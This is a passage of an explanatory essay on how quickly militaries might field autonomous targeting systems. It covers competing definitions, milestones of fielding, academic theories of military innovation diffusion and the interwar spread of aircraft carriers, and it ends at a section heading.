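# Forecasting how quickly militaries will field autonomous targeting systems

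## What counts as fielding an autonomous targeting system?

An autonomous targeting system is a weapon or piece of software that does part of the work of finding, identifying, selecting or attacking a target. The term covers programs that search surveillance footage and suggest what to bomb, drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight, munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, and ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles faster than a crew could react. Militaries have long used machines for such work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, trace this history to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same technique would guide boats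 and torpedoes. In Vietnam, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had picked out. By the 1980s, the US Army and Navy had missile batteries and guns that could detect and fire at incoming threats on their own.

Even before looking at any evidence, forecasters often disagree about how long armed forces will take to make autonomous targeting systems a normal way of fighting, because they are counting different things. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons are forty years old and someone who thinks hardly any army has one can both be right, since they may differ over which systems count or what fielding means. In its plain sense, fielding a system means giving it to trained units that can use it in operations, which is more than inventing, testing or buying it.

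### The steps of an attack

An attack on a single target has roughly six steps. People or machines find an object, identify it (as a hostile tank, for example), select it from the possible targets, approve the strike, carry it out, and assess whether it worked. Real procedures are messier. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes how staff following NATO's official targeting cycle start with a pool of candidates and narrow it by repeatedly applying operational and legal criteria until some are approved. Because selection consists of many small decisions, a machine can make some of them while people make the rest.

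Four kinds of system take over different slices.

| System | Find | Identify | Select | Approve | Strike | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | machine | machine | machine proposes, person chooses | person | person, with a separate weapon | mostly people |
| Terminal guidance | person | person | person | person | machine finishes the attack | person |
| Loitering munition that searches for a class of target | machine | machine | machine, within a class a person has set | person, once, at launch | machine | person |
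| Defensive gun such as Phalanx | machine | machine | machine | person, once, by switching it on | machine | machine |

Targeting software proposes, ranks or processes targets while a person approves the strike. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a simple version in which computer vision draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Horowitz and Kahn argue that such programs are not weapon systems but part of the planning before a weapon is used. The weapon that carries out the strike may have a great deal of autonomy or none. Sari notes that a headquarters has far more computing power than a munition can carry, so he expects weapons, for the foreseeable future, to do only narrow tasks late in the targeting process, such as matching an object against a stored profile.

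Terminal guidance comes at the end of the targeting sequence, after a person has found and chosen the target. The drone or missile only has to stay on it.

The term "loitering munition" is confusing because it covers two different kinds of weapon. One kind circles until the right moment to hit a target that a person has already designated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* points out that the US definition of an autonomous weapon excludes this kind. The other kind searches for its own targets. The Israeli Harpy, for example, can stay over an area for several hours to search for enemy radars and destroy them, according to Michael Klare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019). A person sets the area, time and category of target before launch but does not choose the particular radar.

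The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships. According to Sari, it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that older defensive systems like this sit next to their users and respond to fixed profiles of munitions in the sky, so an operator has a fair chance of understanding what will trigger them.

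Most of the argument is about the "approve" column. A person still approves the use of the Harpy and the Phalanx, but before anyone knows which object the weapon will hit.

### What the Pentagon and the Geneva negotiators count

The glossary of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) The category includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can stop but which can fire without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and home in, provided the operator decides what to attack. Under these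 definitions, the Phalanx is autonomous and terminal guidance is semi-autonomous.

Much then depends on how wide a "group" can be. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous when a pilot sends it at a column she has spotted, but the same missile functions as an autonomous weapon when she sends it to look for any tank of a given model. Missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker turns on. This makes autonomous weapons hard to count, because the hardware alone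 does not determine which category a weapon belongs in.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines, although a mine goes off without anyone choosing its victim. It covers only weapon systems, so it excludes targeting software of the kind Horowitz and Kahn describe. Its definitions determine which weapons need an extra layer of review. Lawfare stresses that the directive bans nothing, contrary to a common misreading.

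In Geneva, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980, have discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) since 2014. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has gone through several definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) recorded one from November 2024, which covered systems that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a system to identify, select and engage a target. Under that draft, a weapon still counts even if a person sets the parameters of its targets, and even if its users aim it at objects and kill nobody. The negotiators kept the option of excluding certain types of system later.

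The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and 128 countries agreed to the text, as AFP reported in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text describes weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can, without intervention by an operator, identify and select a target and attack it "in a way that results in loss of life". Negotiators treat this as a characterization, which falls just short of a definition.

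In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari considers the Geneva wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. Because the new wording also depends on what a combination is *capable* of, a literal reader might have to include every sensor and analysis program that could feed an autonomous weapon, all of which the Pentagon's definition leaves out. A count based on the Geneva wording could therefore be much larger than one based on the American definition, even for the same arsenals.

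Neither text explains what "select" means. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, complained about this years ago: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Sari sets out two readings. If selection includes the operator's choice of a category ("enemy vehicles of this type"), then people and machines share it, and no existing weapon selects entirely by itself. If selection means only finding a particular member of that category, the machine does all of it, but only because this reading ignores the person's contribution. He would rather ask how the operator and the system divide the work.

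### The 2026 argument over the Pentagon's definitions

The core of the American definition has barely changed since 2012; the 2023 revision only replaced "human" with "operator". In July 2026, after the White House ordered the directive revised within 90 days, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update that keeps the existing structure. He argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, want a common vocabulary across services, agencies and countries.

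Horowitz and Kahn argue that the trouble comes from treating autonomy as a yes-or-no question. They see it as a spectrum, where a weapon's position depends on both its technology and how people choose to use it. As a recent example of the confusion, they cite the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. It arose partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was talking about "fully autonomous weapons" while the Pentagon was talking about "autonomous weapon systems", a much wider class.

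For forecasting, the critics have a point. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that the usual definition covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades. Under that definition, a forecast that some military will have an autonomous weapon system in service by 2030 is worthless, because it was already true in 1980. But if autonomy is treated as a spectrum, nobody can name the day on which an army passed a given point on it. A usable forecast probably has to specify which steps the machine performs, against what kind of target, and what has to happen for the system to count as fielded.

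### Five milestones

The Pentagon's definition of fielding, added in 2023, is making a weapon available for operational use or putting it into such use, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments. The definition covers prototypes, so even a single unit with a few of them could meet it. Much of the public argument about when militaries will field autonomous targeting systems is about some other event, and there are at least five candidates.

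First combat use gets the most news coverage. It can come very early, when a few prototypes reach the front with the manufacturer's engineers alongside the crew, or late, since a ship may carry a defensive gun for years before anyone fires a missile at it. Official entry into service is when a military accepts the system, normally after testing and evaluation, and hands it to a unit. Purchase in quantity can be tracked through budgets and production figures, which are often public, but drones in a warehouse add little to what an army can do if it has no trained pilots for them.

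Routine use by ordinary units is harder for outsiders to observe. It means that an average battalion, with no special status or visiting experts, has the system, trains with it, can get spare parts and uses it without asking permission from above. Doctrine (a military's official account of how its forces should fight) assumes that the system is available. Of the five, this is closest to a normal way of fighting. Spread to many states is separate and can happen before routine use, since a government can buy a finished weapon from abroad long before its own units have worked out how to use it.

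The steps in fielding a weapon can happen in different orders. The Phalanx went into production in 1978 and entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. But an army at war may use a weapon in combat for a year before any official accepts it.

### Phalanx, Harpy and the words "already fielded"

Whether the Phalanx shows that militaries have already fielded autonomous weapons depends on the definition. The gun has qualified since 1980 under the definition in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and it also qualifies under that of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Both cover weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The Phalanx probably qualifies under the Geneva text of 2026 too. It typically fires at missiles, which have nobody aboard, but it can also fire at attacking aircraft, and the text applies to what a weapon is capable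 of doing. A later treaty might still exempt defensive guns, in which case the Phalanx would no longer qualify even though the gun had not changed.

Klare would not count the Phalanx. He expects an autonomous weapon to have a mobile platform that surveys its surroundings and goes after what it finds. The Phalanx fires by itself when a ship is under attack, but it cannot go out to search for enemy forces, and human operators are always present to take over. So in a 2019 article that discusses the Phalanx by name, he could write that nations had for the most part "yet to deploy" fully autonomous weapon systems. An AFP report carried by Arab News in September 2026 stated without qualification that countries were already using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Much happened in the seven years between the two statements, but part of the difference is that their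 terms cover different weapons.

The Harpy is harder to exclude. It searches for its targets, and "any enemy radar in this area" is a class of target rather than a specific group, so it passes the American test and most of Klare's. Klare names it as one of the few weapons with this ability. The disagreement here is about which milestone to forecast, rather than how to define the weapon. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* summarises a 2017 survey of existing systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that weapons able to acquire and engage targets by themselves were mostly defensive, and that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to do so. Given the Harpy, at least one military had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon by then, but ordinary units were not routinely attacking with such weapons. Radars give away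 their position by transmitting, so a drone that homes in on them is weak evidence about how soon an infantry battalion will trust a machine to pick out a truck.

### The adoption curve

The milestones are easier to tell apart on a graph of the share of potential users who have adopted an innovation over time. For many successful innovations, the curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero while a few enthusiasts struggle with early versions, rises steeply once the innovation works and others can copy those who have it, and flattens when few potential users are left to adopt it.

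Consider a hypothetical army of a hundred battalions that begins to adopt a new targeting system. After three years, two battalions have it, and one of them has used it in combat. Ten battalions have it after seven years, eighty after eleven, and all hundred after sixteen. An observer who equates fielding with first combat use would date it to year three, while one who waits for routine use in most of the army would date it to year nine or ten.

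There are two such curves, one for a system's spread through a single military and one for its spread from state to state, and they can rise at different speeds. The long flat start causes forecasters the most trouble. At that stage, an innovation that is about to spread widely looks like one that never will, because both have a few units, some promising trials and perhaps a first use in combat. People recognise the S-shape mainly in innovations that went on to succeed.

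## Why do some military innovations spread faster than others?

Some innovations never get past the slow early stage of adoption, even when the weapon works. Between 1850 and 1880, the French navy was the first to have an ironclad warship, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship, but France still failed to overtake Britain at sea. Michael Horowitz, whose example is cited in Larsen's *Power and Arms* (2018), attributes the failure to disagreements within the navy that kept the new ships out of its strategy.

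The French record fits poorly with Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which treated military imitation as close to automatic. Waltz expected competition to push rivals towards the same methods, until their weapons "begin to look the same all over the world". If he was right, an innovation should spread about as fast as states come to fear it. Several later theories try to explain why copying is often much slower, but they disagree about the cause.

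### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a military needs both the money to buy or build a technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. His adoption-capacity theory covers major military innovations, meaning new ways of fighting rather than new equipment alone. Each has a "demonstration point", when someone first shows the world what it can do. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima (*Book Review*, Yale Review of International Studies).

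Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for the resources a state must mobilise to adopt an innovation. It rises with unit cost, and it is higher for purely military technology because no private firm is paying to develop it for other customers. Cheap hardware with a civilian market has low financial intensity, expensive hardware with only military uses has high financial intensity, and the two mixed cases count as medium. Unit cost also affects how much a force can learn by trial and error. An army can issue cheap rifles and see what goes wrong, but an air force can't experiment as freely with a B-2 bomber, which costs one to two billion dollars.

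Organisational capital is harder to define. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning the parts of a military's doctrine, education and training that allow it to change how it works. Two innovations that Larsen discusses, which reached the Royal Navy at about the same time, show why it matters. The all-big-gun battleship required gunnery officers to learn advanced mathematics, but the navy's task was still to win gun battles between large ships. The submarine and the torpedo threatened that way of fighting. Admiral John Fisher tried but failed to move the navy towards a defence based on small torpedo craft.

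Because nobody can observe a stockpile of this kind directly, Horowitz relies on three indicators:

- Critical task focus is how narrowly an organisation defines its job, which he judges from internal documents. The US Army in Vietnam identified its job with overwhelming firepower, and so found it hard to take up counterinsurgency.
- Experimentation is how much an organisation spends on trying out new ways of working, which he takes from budgets.
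- Organisational age, for a national military, is the time since the country last changed regime or lost a major war. Horowitz assumes that institutions become more rigid when nothing has shaken them for a long time.

Larsen estimates how much organisational capital an innovation demands by looking at how much the first adopter had. For autonomous targeting, the estimate may depend heavily on which military the forecaster treats as the first adopter. Choosing the US Navy, with its Phalanx gun, may give a quite different answer from choosing Israel, with its Harpy. Larsen concedes that the first-adopter test is flawed, and adds that an innovation's organisational demands can fall over time.

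Putting the two requirements together gives four combinations. The predictions and examples are Horowitz's, as Larsen reproduces them.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Cheap and easy: spreads fast. Example: chemical warfare | Cheap but disruptive: medium speed, and tends to threaten established powers. Examples: blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
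| **High cost** | Costly but familiar: medium speed, and tends to help established powers. Example: nuclear weapons | Costly and disruptive: spreads slowly and gives the first adopter a long lead. Example: aircraft carriers |

The table ranks innovations but contains no years, so forecasters cannot use it to predict a date. It is more useful for predicting who will adopt an innovation. The two "Medium" entries represent different patterns. When an innovation is costly but familiar, rich states adopt it and poor ones cannot. When it is cheap but disruptive, almost anyone can afford it, but successful actors struggle to adopt it because they have the most to unlearn.

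The demands an innovation places on adopters can also change over time. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz believes that nuclear weapons have become less expensive as information has spread and more scientists have gained experience, and that this has allowed new adopters to acquire them. If a technology's price is falling quickly, a forecaster probably has to estimate future prices as well as the current one.

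### The dispute over age and size

Horowitz's main statistical test of the theory concerned suicide bombing. The materials for an attack cost about $150, so money cannot explain why most armed groups never adopted the tactic. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz argued that the obstacle was organisational. A group has to recruit and train differently, and its veterans, whose standing rests on other kinds of attack, have reasons to object. Hezbollah adopted the tactic in 1982, the year he treats as its start, before it had settled habits. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both older and well established, never did. Contacts between groups also mattered. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and willing members in the 1990s, but still sent people to Hezbollah to learn the tactic. In Horowitz's data, younger religious groups were especially likely to adopt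 it, and the likelihood dropped sharply with age.

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reworked Horowitz's analysis in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). They concluded that the case does not support adoption-capacity theory once the problems in his design are fixed. Horowitz replied in January 2015 on H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and international relations, and Gilli and Gilli answered him point by point in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

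Part of the argument was about whether age is the right sign of an inflexible organisation. Horowitz took the term "disruptive" innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, and Gilli and Gilli pointed out that Christensen wrote about large firms, not old ones. His examples include young firms that failed to adapt and old firms that succeeded. Gilli and Gilli therefore sorted the armed groups into four size classes, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. They thought the theory implied that larger groups would be less likely to adopt, but greater size either made no difference or made adoption more likely.

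Horowitz answered that Gilli and Gilli had misunderstood him. He said his theory drew on a wider literature, in particular Rebecca Henderson's work on makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and gave no reason to expect size to matter. He also thought the size classes were too crude, since one of them included both a group of 100 and a group of 1,000. He thought it mattered more whether a group was large enough to adopt and still small enough to innovate. Gilli and Gilli quoted a footnote from his 2010 article, in which he had suggested that size might reduce the adoption of disruptive innovations and regretted the lack of data. They added that Henderson, too, wrote about *large* established firms. When Horowitz tested the effect of size himself, his results were much like theirs, with size sometimes having no effect and sometimes a positive one.

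The more damaging criticism was that Horowitz calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later was therefore counted as 23 years old, although it never had time to grow a bureaucracy. Of the 41 adopters among his 233 groups, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or because it was already famous when they formed and some of their founders wanted to use it. Horowitz replied that what mattered was whether a group had formed before or after the tactic's debut in the early 1980s. He also offered a new measure of age and dropped groups that had disbanded before 1987. As far as I can see from the exchange, none of this distinguishes the effect of flexibility from the effect of the tactic's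 fame.

Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz had assumed every group wanted to use suicide bombing, so any group that did not adopt it appeared unable to. They argued that groups turn to suicide bombing when their enemies are too well protected for ordinary attacks. They measured this protection by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles an enemy army had per hundred soldiers. When they included this measure, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. The measure is rough, as Horowitz pointed out, because most of the bombers attacked fixed places such as bases and police stations, and the vehicle data stop in 2001.

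Gilli and Gilli make the stronger case about suicide bombing, but their criticism does less damage to Horowitz's theory as a whole. They accept that organisational obstacles generally slow the spread of military innovations, and found such obstacles in their own work on drones. Horowitz also measures age differently for states, from the last regime change or lost war, so the flaw in the 2006 calculation does not apply to them.

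Other criticisms do carry over. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies warns of circular reasoning, because if nobody can define organisational capital precisely, analysts may conclude that a state had enough of it because the state succeeded. The reviewer also complains that Horowitz treats adoption as all or nothing, which would count the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army as equal adopters of the rifle. The theory also does little to explain why a state would want an innovation in the first place. In *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, Wyatt applies adoption capacity to Indonesia and Singapore and adds the threats a country faces and the attitudes of its public to Horowitz's list. These additions seem sensible, although each one makes it easier to explain any outcome afterwards.

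### Careers, civilians and the fear of defeat

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that the way militaries promote officers holds back innovation. He treats peacetime and wartime innovation as separate processes with different timetables. In peacetime, respected senior officers first have to conclude that the world has changed and work out a new "theory of victory", an account of how the next war will be won. They turn this theory into tasks for units to practise. Then they create a promotion path so that officers who specialise in the new tasks can reach high command without going back to the old ones.

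The promotion path makes the process slow. If the best young officers see that careers in a new speciality end at the rank of major, they will avoid it, and future generals will all have made their names in something else. An officer who joins a new branch at 22 needs roughly 25 years to become a general. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) draws the same lesson from an earlier Rosen essay, that military institutions take generations to change even though technology may change very quickly.

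Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that militaries resist change unless something forces it on them, because they are bureaucracies that protect their size, wealth and independence and dislike uncertainty. The pressure can come from combat experience with a new technology, from a serious defeat, or from civilians who intervene because they fear one. Civilians rarely know enough to redesign an army, so they rely on the expertise of maverick officers. When the threat is low, civilians leave the generals alone and change is slow. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* classes Posen's account as top-down, with civilian leaders driving change, and Rosen's as bottom-up, with change coming from competition within a service.

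The US Army's response to President Kennedy is hard for Posen's theory to explain. In the early 1960s, Kennedy directly ordered the army to prepare for counterinsurgency. Larsen recounts that the army made cosmetic changes to its training and went into Vietnam badly prepared for the war it had to fight. Rosen would have expected this, since he doubts that outside pressure is often enough to change how a service fights. A defender of Posen could reply that nobody in Washington in 1961 thought the United States itself might be conquered, so the pressure was never very strong. That reply is fair, but it shows how hard it is to say in advance how much threat is enough to make a military change.

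A forecaster who believes Rosen should look for warning signs in promotion lists, while one who believes Posen should look at how frightened defence ministers are.

### Copying a weapon and spreading a skill

The theories so far are mostly about whether a military is willing and able to reorganise, but Gilli and Gilli focus on whether it can build the weapon. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that copying one now takes much of the same industrial and scientific base as inventing it. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. Engineers gain it through years of making thousands of parts work together, and a spy cannot get it by stealing blueprints. They contrast imperial Germany's quick development of a battleship to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 stealth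 fighter.

The Chinese example is dated, since China now builds its own stealth fighter in large numbers, though nobody knows how it would perform against an F-22. The general point still applies to weapons with no civilian counterparts, and Horowitz agrees with much of it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he says that few actors can imitate a technology such as stealth, which is expensive, complex and useful only to militaries. Railways, by contrast, spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted them, and no army could keep an advantage in them for long. The disagreement over autonomous targeting is therefore partly about whether it is more like stealth or railways.

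In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses economic history to study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many other technologies and industries. He argues that the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that spreads it widely through its economy, which may not be the country that invented it or makes the most impressive version. The main constraint, in his account, is the supply of ordinary engineers with standardised training who can adapt the technology to local uses. He argues that the United States pulled ahead in the late nineteenth century because its mechanical engineers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, even though Germany was stronger in much of advanced science.

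Ding and Allan Dafoe have extended the argument to war, using the military history of electricity. They expect general-purpose technologies to affect armed forces broadly but after long delays. Horowitz also calls AI a general-purpose technology, but in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* he expects its wide availability to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas. Both predictions could be right, because many states might obtain the same targeting program within a year or two while only those with enough technicians get it working in every brigade.

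### What each theory predicts for autonomous targeting

A war for survival is a poor test of these theories compared with peacetime, because most of them allow for rapid change during such a war. Posen expects it, Rosen treats wartime innovation as a separate process, and Horowitz can attribute it to any recent upheaval in the army in question.

Adoption-capacity theory gives different predictions for different systems. In 2018, Horowitz thought that Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyse drone video automatically, would be fairly easy to absorb because it did not threaten any high-status job or change how the services operate. Swarms of cheap drones that take over work from crewed aircraft would be much harder, especially for an air force run by fighter pilots. Targeting software should therefore spread quickly among rich, established militaries, while swarms should spread most easily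 among smaller militaries and those that have recently suffered a shock. The theory would look weaker if an old, undefeated military with a narrow idea of its job reorganised around swarms as quickly as a young one, or if well-funded forces bought targeting software but spent a decade using it only in a few special units. For either test to be fair, a forecaster has to rate each military's capacity to adopt the technology before seeing what that military does.

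Rosen's theory implies that, in peacetime, ordinary units will not routinely use autonomous systems until specialists in those systems have a career path to senior command. If an army created that path in 2027, it would produce its first generals in about 2050, though units could change well before then as those officers reached the middle ranks. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a peacetime army whose ordinary battalions fight with autonomous weapons while officers are still promoted entirely through the old branches. Targeting software is a weaker test because, if it only helps an existing headquarters do its usual work faster, it might not be what Rosen means by an innovation and would need no new career path.

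In Posen's account, how quickly a military innovates depends on how much the state fears defeat. If he is right, states that think they could lose a war soon will field autonomous weapons first, with civilian leaders pushing reluctant armed services to adopt them. Secure states will run trials for years. A Secure country whose generals adopted such weapons quickly and without civilian pressure would be evidence against his account. So would a badly threatened country whose leaders demanded the weapons and paid for them but still could not get the army to change.

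If Gilli and Gilli are right about complexity, crude autonomous weapons may turn up in many places, but for a long time only a few industrial powers will be able to build the best ones, meaning those that keep working under jamming and in bad weather and share data with the rest of a force. A middle-income state or an armed group would refute this by building an equally good system within a few years of the leader, but not by importing one, since a buyer does not have to know how to build what it buys. The argument depends heavily on whether software is as hard to copy as a stealth fighter.

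In Ding's theory, the speed of adoption depends on the supply of technically trained people, both in the wider economy and in the units themselves. Having enough technicians to adapt, repair and retrain ordinary systems should matter more than having the best AI laboratory, and the full military effect should take decades. The theory would be weakened if a military with few technically trained people reached routine use across its whole force well before one with plenty of them, or if targeting systems became so easy to use that the number of technicians stopped mattering.

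## How did aircraft carriers spread, and what held navies back?

Horowitz uses aircraft carriers as his example of an innovation that is both costly and disruptive, and historians have documented their spread well enough to date it. Britain, Japan and the United States all built carriers in the 1920s. Hone and Mandeles (1987) note in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* that all three had started from the same position in 1919, having to fit new technology into their doctrine and organisation while budgets shrank. Twenty years later, their naval air arms were very different.

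### From Argus to Midway

Britain used a carrier in combat before it had finished building one. In July 1918, seven fighters took off from HMS Furious, a half-converted battlecruiser, and destroyed two German airships in their shed. HMS Argus, the first carrier with a clear deck from end to end, entered service that September, too late to fight in the First World War. The American carrier Langley, a converted coal ship, followed in March 1922, and Japan's Hosho in December. The US Navy experimented with Langley for more than two years before adding it to the battle fleet. In late 1927 it received two much larger carriers, Saratoga and Lexington, each able to carry over 80 aircraft. Both were converted from unfinished battlecruisers, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed.

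| Navy | First carrier in service | Landmark attack in war | Carriers used | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Argus, September 1918 | Taranto, November 1940 | 1 | 22 |
| Japan | Hosho, December 1922 | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 6 | 19 |
| United States | Langley, March 1922 | Midway, June 1942 | 3 | 20 |

At Taranto, 21 British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour. The attack on Pearl Harbor, 23 years after Argus entered service, was the first by a large force of carriers working together and used about 350 planes. At Midway, American carrier planes sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor, and Japan never recovered from the loss.

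Resistance by conservative admirals explains only part of those 23 years. The big navies fought no major war at sea between 1918 and 1939, so a navy that had mastered carriers by 1935 would have had little chance to prove it. The planes also had to improve, and an admiral who staked the fleet on carriers in 1925 would have been relying on planes that did not yet exist. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) compares an American torpedo plane designed in 1934, which could carry a thousand-pound torpedo 700 miles, with one designed in 1939, which could carry 1,600 pounds for 1,200 miles.

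The interval is shorter when measured to peacetime exercises. The US Navy first tried its large carriers in a major exercise in January 1929, less than seven years after Langley entered service. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, the tactical experiments of the 1920s had become fleet doctrine by the 1930s.

### Moffett's bureau and the aviators

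Rear Admiral William Moffett commanded the battleship Mississippi before moving to aviation. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, pilots had experimented there with flying wheeled planes from a wooden deck built over a gun turret. In 1921 he became the first chief of the navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics, and he held the post until he died in an airship crash in 1933. The bureau set the requirements for new aircraft, prepared the aviation budget, ran a factory, and controlled the training of pilots and, to some degree, their promotion.

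Because one office handled all of this, the navy could turn a lesson from an exercise into a new plane fairly quickly. The carrier Ranger, for example, was too small for the torpedo planes that flew from Saratoga. Hone and colleagues recount that the bureau asked manufacturers for a new dive-bomber in 1934, picked a winner in 1935 and had the plane in squadrons by April 1938. A modified version became the Dauntless, the dive-bomber that did most of the damage at Midway.

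In June 1926 Congress reserved the command of carriers for qualified pilots and for "observers", who flew as crew after a shorter course. The rule gave ships to command to aviators, who were frustrated in that decade by limited careers and a lack of command responsibilities, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Roaring Twenties*. It survives in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, with naval flight officers in place of observers.

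The rule also brought in ambitious officers from the older branches, which helped the navy avoid part of the 25-year wait that Rosen's theory implies. Ernest King qualified as a pilot in 1927 at 48, commanded Lexington, and led the US Navy in the Second World War. William Halsey qualified at 52 and became one of the best-known carrier commanders of the Pacific war. Officers who had started as aviators rose at the pace Rosen would expect. Marc Mitscher, who had been flying since 1916, was still a captain in 1941. Even at Midway, two admirals who had never qualified as aviators, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, led the American carrier forces. The law allowed this because it covered the command of ships and air units but not of fleets.

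### What the exercises could settle

The January 1929 exercise, Fleet Problem IX, was a mock attack on the Panama Canal. Joseph Reeves, who commanded the attackers' aircraft, left the battleships behind and took Saratoga and a single cruiser on a long detour. He launched 70 planes around dawn, 140 miles from the canal. They surprised the defenders, and the umpires declared two sets of locks destroyed.

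Battleships then came upon Saratoga in fog and "sank" it, and a submarine soon "sank" it again, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*. The day before, battleships had emerged from a squall 15 miles from Lexington and opened fire. The umpires should have ruled Lexington sunk, but they ruled it damaged because they wanted to keep it in the exercise.

Officers drew different conclusions from the result. Admiral William Pratt, who had led the attacking force, thought disabling the canal was worth losing a carrier. Admiral Henry Wiley, the fleet's commander, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried about how exposed the carriers had been. Eugene Wilson, Reeves's chief of staff, left the navy convinced that the raid had ruined his career. Many years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, he described it as the first step towards the carrier task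 forces of the Pacific war. Reeves rose to command the US Fleet.

Wiley was right to worry. According to Hone and colleagues, navies had still not worked out by early 1941 how to defend their carriers against a well-executed attack by bombers from an enemy carrier. Every fighter a carrier took for its own defence took the space of a bomber, and the fighters of the mid-1930s were hardly faster than the planes they were meant to shoot down. In 1936 Reeves complained to Washington about "so-called fighters that cannot destroy enemy planes". Mitscher, then at the Bureau of Aeronautics, suggested removing a fighter squadron from each carrier until the argument was settled, while keeping enough fighters on two ships to continue development.

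Radar did much to solve the problem. British carriers in the Mediterranean used it to direct their fighters towards Italian bombers, and American observers reported on the method after Britain invited them aboard in the winter of 1940. Halsey tested it on the carrier Yorktown in July and August 1941, but the US Navy did not make it a very effective defence until the summer of 1944. Sceptics of the carrier were therefore right about one serious weakness for most of the interwar period, although they could not have known that radar would reduce it.

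The US Navy expanded its carrier force quickly once the war began. It had five first-line carriers in 1939. By the end of the war, American shipyards had added 17 large carriers, 8 light ones and 77 small escort carriers, and the number of navy pilots had grown from 4,112 in 1941 to 49,819 in 1945. After two decades of slow adoption, the navy managed this expansion in about four years because it already had a training system, tested procedures and good designs.

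### How Britain lost its lead

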